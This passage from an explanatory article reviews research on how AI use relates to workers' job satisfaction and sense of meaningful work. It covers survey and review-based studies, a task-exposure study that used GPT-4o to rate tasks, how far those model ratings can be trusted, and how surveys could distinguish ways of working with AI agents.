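The curve could arise because people choose whether to write a review. If a company automates most of its customer service and dismisses half the team, the dismissed workers have a strong reason to post an angry review, while those who stayed may not bother. The company's rating then falls even if the remaining employees like their work. Workers at a company that has introduced one useful tool have no such reason to complain.

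Neither study recorded whether the reviewers used AI. Occupations with moderate exposure to AI also differ from the rest in many other ways, including how demand for their skills has changed. Reviews are mostly about the employer, so a rise in satisfaction with pay is poor evidence that the work itself feels more worthwhile.

Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with reviews by using a representative survey of Chinese workers. They also found that satisfaction rose with the level of AI and then fell. Fear of job loss and outdated skills reduced satisfaction at high levels of AI, especially among less-skilled workers. But they measured AI by region rather than by person, and regions with a lot of AI may have had unusual labour markets. Their data also end in 2018, so they don't cover generative AI.

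The Finnish data show no sign of the curve. Users who said AI was not at all essential to their work were 0.15 points more satisfied than people who did not use it, and those who called it fully essential were 0.14 points more satisfied. The two middle groups were about as satisfied as non-users. If anything, moderate users were the least satisfied, but the groups are so small that all these differences could be due to chance. Heavy use in Finland in 2023 may also have been moderate by late-2026 standards.

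Which tasks AI takes over may matter more than how much workers use it. Bryson and colleagues cite research by Liu and Li (2025), who found that AI could leave people feeling alienated from their work if it automated a large share of their core tasks. For example, an architect who uses AI for six hours a day to check building regulations might be happier than one who uses it for one hour a day to design the façade.

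### Which tasks AI could take

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked what people think of the tasks that AI is likely to affect. They recruited 202 US workers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The workers rated 171 tasks from a US government database of occupations, and each task had ratings from at least three people who knew it very well. The 33 questions included whether the task was pointless, whether it allowed freedom, how happy it made people and whether it built relationships.

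The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same questions for 10,131 tasks, prompting it to respond as a worker in each task's occupation. They used a patent-based index to estimate which tasks AI could do or greatly speed up, and compared 3,179 computer-based tasks that were likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that were not.

Exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Examples include an art director working out a basic layout and an actuary tabulating the probability of natural disasters. Less exposed tasks relied more on noticing emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and supporting social connection, such as when a counsellor helps a student whose personal problems are affecting their studies.

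This challenges the hope that AI will take the dull work and leave people the interesting part. The art director might lose the fun of making the first sketch but still have to attend the budget meeting. But if AI leaves people the tasks that involve others, it could protect the relationships that were most closely associated with meaningfulness in Nikolova and Cnossen's European survey.

The findings are less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Answers differed clearly between exposed and less exposed tasks on only seven of the 33 questions, and the researchers counted any difference above 0.1 points on a five-point scale as large enough to matter. The seven did not include the question of whether a task felt "meaningful or worthwhile", or any question about pointless work. The study therefore offers no sign that AI will mainly take pointless tasks, and it does not show that AI will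 mainly take the most meaningful ones.

People may also keep doing an exposed task. Patents describe what inventors hope to build, and an employer may use the technology differently or not at all. The art director might ask AI for twenty layouts and enjoy choosing among them, or might have to accept the first one. The workers rated their tasks in general and did not compare doing them with and without AI.

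Ranjit and colleagues suggest designing software so that people write down two or three of their own ideas before AI produces a draft. They did not test this, but it resembles the approach in Lee and colleagues' experiment in which people wrote a draft first.

### How far to trust ratings from a language model

The workers rated fewer than 2% of the tasks in the full analysis, so most of the results depend on how well GPT-4o predicts workers' ratings. On average, its rating of a task differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on the five-point scale, only slightly more than the difference of about 1.0 between two workers rating the same task.

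The researchers also tested whether adding the model as an extra rater improved overall agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.74. But when they shuffled the model's ratings across tasks, agreement still rose by 0.08. About three quarters of the 0.11 increase therefore came from adding a rater with steady scores, and only about a quarter from the model's ability to tell tasks apart.

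A consistent bias in GPT-4o's ratings would matter more than random errors, which would mostly cancel out across thousands of tasks even if they were large. The model has learned from a great deal of writing about jobs, in which design sounds enjoyable and record-keeping sounds dull, but an art director who lays out dozens of banner advertisements a month might not enjoy it. If the model overrated the pleasure of such tasks by only 0.2 points, it could produce a difference as large as the ones the researchers looked for. They acknowledge that its ratings were more uniform than people's, and more optimistic in some sectors.

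The most useful check, the analysis that used only the workers' ratings, supported six of the seven differences, including those for happiness and freedom, but not the one for creativity. The claim that AI threatens creative tasks in particular therefore depends on the model's ratings. The other six differences are more believable, at least for the kinds of jobs that the workers covered. Those jobs came from 12 of the 19 sectors of the economy that the model's ratings covered, so the other seven had no human ratings for comparison.

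A model's predictions are also least reliable where workers' experience of their jobs is changing fastest. GPT-4o was trained on decades of writing about what translators or programmers enjoy, but on much less about how they feel after a year of directing AI agents.

### Surveys and AI agents

None of these surveys reports separate results for people who work with AI agents. The Finnish questions date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish between types of AI. The most recent data are from the American survey that Bather and colleagues analysed. About 9% of employed adults in that survey had used AI for one kind of task, and 17% had used it for six or more. But someone who asked a chatbot to improve a paragraph and someone who had an agent write a whole report could both have counted "writing" as one task.

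Questions about how often workers use AI have the same weakness. A lawyer who directs an agent's work on a contract and one who only approves finished contracts could both say they use AI every day.

A survey could distinguish between ways of working with AI by asking who sets the goal, who does the main part of the work, whether the person can change the result and whom clients thank for it. Statistics Finland has repeated its survey of working life since 1977 and could add these questions alongside one on meaningfulness. If it also interviewed the same people more than once, researchers could see whether those who only approve an AI agent's work already found their jobs less worthwhile before the agent arrived.
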